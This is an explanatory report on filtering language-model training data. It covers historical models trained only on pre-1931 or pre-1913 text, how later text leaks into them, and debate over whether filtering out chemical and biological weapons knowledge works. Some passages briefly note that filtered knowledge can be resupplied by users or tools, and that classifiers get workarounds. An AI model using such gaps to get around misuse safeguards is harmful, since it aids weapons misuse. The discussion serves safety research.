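Some large language models resemble those in filtering experiments but were trained for other purposes. Historians and AI researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, so the models lack later discoveries and inventions. AI companies have also released models after filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data. Some models of both kinds are larger than the 7-billion-parameter models in the biggest filtering experiments, but few can be compared with a similar model trained on the missing text.

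### A date as the filter

The largest historical model in the table below is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it books from Harvard's library. They also describe Ranke-4B, a family of models from a team of economic historians. An online summary by iamwil, *History-LLMs Project*, lists the models' training cutoffs as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The training text in *GPT-1905* ends just before Einstein published special relativity.

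| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Five, from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | About 40 billion tokens |

Text from before 1931 covers algebra, formal logic and mechanical calculators, but not electronic computers. Limiting training data to this text therefore removes computing but leaves the work that led up to it, much as a filter removes a topic but leaves related text. The date limit also removes every other later development, along with modern vocabulary and style, so a low score on computing tasks can have many causes.

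### Comparison with a modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of compute, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, though it did about as well on language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

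A lack of later knowledge can't directly explain the other half, since the remaining questions would have made sense in 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect the causes are differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Comparing the model with its twin therefore controls for design and compute, but not for the quality of the text.

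Luo and colleagues measured the effect of style using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only examples on fairly timeless topics, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern language model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Modern prose | Old-fashioned prose |
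|---|---|---|
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie fell from 15 points to less than two on the rewritten set. That set is smaller, and rewriting may have made some examples harder, but the historical models did no worse on it, so unfamiliar style probably explains much of the original gap.

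The Ranke-4B models could provide a cleaner comparison. The 1933 and 1939 models presumably differ mainly in six years of text, so the later one could serve as a rough unfiltered baseline for the earlier one on events between those years. The ChronoGPT series has even smaller steps, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918.

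### Learning to program from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They gave models problems from HumanEval, a test of Python programming, with randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. A model passed a problem if any of its 100 attempts was correct. They compared pairs of historical and modern models trained with different amounts of compute. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that included code, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

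Every correct program from a historical model was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function to decode it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

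Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is plausible, since people wrote about ciphers long before 1931. But the scoring is generous. A model that makes the right change in only 1% of attempts would still pass 63% of the time.

The result also depends heavily on the examples in the prompt, which give the model material from the target domain after training. Without them, talkie could hardly write any Python, because the names of Python's commands are largely arbitrary. To find out what old mathematics and logic contributed, researchers would have to train another historical model without those subjects and give it the same examples.

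### Later events and inventions

A historical model can also show how well past text predicts the future. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Their measure is bits per byte, a form of loss that allows comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss on the description}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

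Surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of that rise could occur because descriptions of later events are harder for any model to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, credits earlier researchers with pointing out that such a rise needs a control model for comparison. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the control. Its surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries, while that of the historical models rose around their cutoffs, so the missing text is the likely cause.

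*Wieszcz-XIX* cites a 2021 finding that increasing model size alone doesn't overcome this problem. That fits the information limit, because many events depend on accidents that earlier text doesn't determine. A model trained on text up to 1930 might infer that another European war was likely, but not the date of a particular battle.

Inventions are a better test of what a model can derive. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether historical models can arrive at ideas such as a 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and a 1942 patent for photocopying. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results from such tests.

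Special relativity would be a particularly useful test for GPT-1905. The model's training text should cover much of the physics Einstein started from, including Lorentz's work on electrons, so a failure would probably reflect the model's limited ability rather than missing observations. However, failure by a 3-billion-parameter model would be weak evidence of what a much larger one could do. A success would be convincing only if the training text contained no later physics.

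### Checking for later text

Keeping out later text has proved difficult. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed in the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie answers that a second world war is unlikely. A model's answer to a direct question may therefore not show what it has learned from leaked text.

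Luo and colleagues checked for leakage more systematically, with 1,744 questions about events from 1700 to 2025. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Another language model graded the answers. Strict grading required the correct year, and loose grading required only some correct information beyond the description.

| Model, after training to follow instructions | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, loose | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, loose |
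|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The loose scores after the cutoff correspond to about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. Some of those answers may be good guesses from the description rather than signs of leakage. The test also misses much of what a model has learned. Before instruction training, talkie met the strict standard on only 2.9% of the events before its cutoff, although it must already have learned most of what it recalled after that training. A recall rate near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing about later events.

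Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's correct answers, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. The catalogue sometimes dates a volume by the year its series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913. Later text can also enter through library stamps and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription software, built on modern AI models, sometimes inserted modern facts into old documents.

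Training a model to hold a conversation can introduce modern material as well. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during this training, and the 7-billion-parameter version ended up writing in lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely from words in the historical source passages.

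Levine and colleagues' own findings show that historical models are not fully protected from contamination, although the paper calls them free of it "by construction". This matters most for tests of invention, because one leaked physics article could make a model appear to have worked out relativity. It probably matters less for the Python test, where the historical models did so badly that they can't have learned much from leaked code.

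### What AI companies disclose

AI companies usually say little about how they filter training data. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI states that it filtered harmful content from the training data of its gpt-oss models, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content from an earlier model, GPT-4o. The passage doesn't give the amount of text removed or the filters' error rates. OpenAI describes its training data more generally in the *GPT-5* system card, mentioning filters for personal information and classifiers for harmful or sensitive content.

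Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that private companies have the resources to study filtering but avoid revealing details of their pretraining because of competition and worries about copyright. She said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

The study by Chen and colleagues, published by Anthropic, includes a comparison with an unfiltered model, but its models were made for research. Cost also limited the study's choice of filter. The best classifier tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed documents and false alarms) of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used a much smaller model that scored 0.94.

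In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A company that wanted one model with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it would have to train both, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest scale. Anthropic suggests Roland and colleagues' removable modules as a possible alternative, but says no Claude model in use has them. It also says some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither method could separate them cleanly.

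Broader surveys treat filtering as one safeguard among several. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists it alongside training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and testing before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but limited by cost, errors and damage to the quality of the remaining data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that users can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge later.

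### Why gpt-oss needs an unfiltered twin

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained gpt-oss on about half as much text from several biology datasets as it otherwise would have. The researchers compared it with o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which did not have the same reduction and scores about the same on general tests of science and mathematics. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but its scores were about what its general ability would predict, so they concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect.

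This could mean that other text replaced the missing biology, but halving the biology text should have only a small effect even if no other text helps. If loss above its floor falls as $D^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the amount of biology text, then halving $D$ multiplies this excess loss by $2^{\beta}$. With $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.2, the excess loss rises by 7% to 15%.

The comparison also concerns the reduced datasets rather than the filter for weapons-related text, since o4-mini may have had that filter too. The two models differ in other ways as well, and their scores on some tests are far apart. According to OpenAI's model card, gpt-oss did significantly better than o4-mini on realistic health conversations. On a translated general-knowledge exam, it scored about three points lower in French and eight points lower in Yoruba. A biology filter would not explain the Yoruba gap. Unrelated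 differences this large could easily hide a small effect of filtering.

Calculating how much of a capability a released model kept after filtering requires the score of an unfiltered twin, meaning the same model trained without the filter. Suppose the released model scores 60% on a biology exam where guessing scores 25%, which puts it 35 points above chance. If the twin would have scored 65%, or 40 points above chance, the released model kept 88% of the above-chance points. If the twin would have scored 90%, or 65 points above chance, the released model kept 54%.

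With only a released model, researchers can measure one of the three losses in the substitutability formula. A twin would let them measure the second, but they would still need a model trained without the adjacent content to measure the third.

Leaving particular tests out of training is a much narrower exclusion. In announcing its model Ergo, Amazon (2026) reports that the model solved 65.4% of a set of software tasks from Amazon's own businesses whose data the company had kept out of training. Ergo presumably learned the necessary skills from other code, so the result shows that it can handle new tasks in a familiar subject but doesn't show that it could do so if the whole subject had been left out of training.

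### The exchange between Wei and O'Brien

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering out text about chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering's main advantage is that a model can't reveal dangerous knowledge it lacks, even if someone steals the model or gets past its other safeguards. But removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on the dangerous capabilities, and removing more gave mixed results. He thought further research could have brought more progress, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science.

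Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools returned, but this didn't give enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, because it can update them when someone finds a workaround. Wei left open whether filtering might work better for subjects with few legitimate uses.

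*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, replied that such accounts were useful but left important questions unanswered. He asked how thorough Anthropic's filters were, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether the company had replaced the removed documents with safe biology. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. His own team's results had been more encouraging. He still expected simple filters to struggle with precise distinctions, but thought too little research was public to say how precise filters could become.

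The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem, because O'Brien's team measured whether a 6.9-billion-parameter model knew certain facts, while Wei was concerned with whether a much more capable model, with tools, could help someone in practice. One participant in the discussion pointed out that bringing such a model below Anthropic's risk threshold is hard, because the threshold is low compared with what the best models can do.

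Part of the disagreement may also come from how people describe the same numbers. Another participant wondered why Wei was so much less positive than Chen and colleagues had been in 2025. Accuracy in the 2025 study fell by 2.9 points, which was a third of the above-chance score, so one person could reasonably call the drop small and another could call it substantial.

Wei's account is the most direct report of a leading company finding that a narrow filter had little effect. The filter would have had little effect if the model rebuilt much of the missing capability from ordinary biology and chemistry text, and the protein models give some reason to expect larger models to do this more. But Wei gave no scores or model sizes, so the result could be explained equally well by target text that got past the filter or by a target domain defined too narrowly. Any contribution from tools is separate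 from this rebuilding, because tools supply the missing text itself.

O'Brien suggested that a company could avoid much of the trade-off by training one model on filtered data for most users, then training a copy further on specialist material for registered scientists. This would cost much less than training two models from scratch. The approach doesn't help with models that anyone can download, because their developers can't control who changes them. For those models, O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering is insufficient by itself, and that even aggressive filtering won't hold up as capabilities improve.

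O'Brien also said that his group and another group wanted to measure how the effects of filtering change with scale, but lacked the compute. A participant in the discussion estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and that the cost rises in proportion to both model size and token count. At that rate, training a model 100 times larger on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $80 million, and training an unfiltered version for comparison would cost another $80 million.
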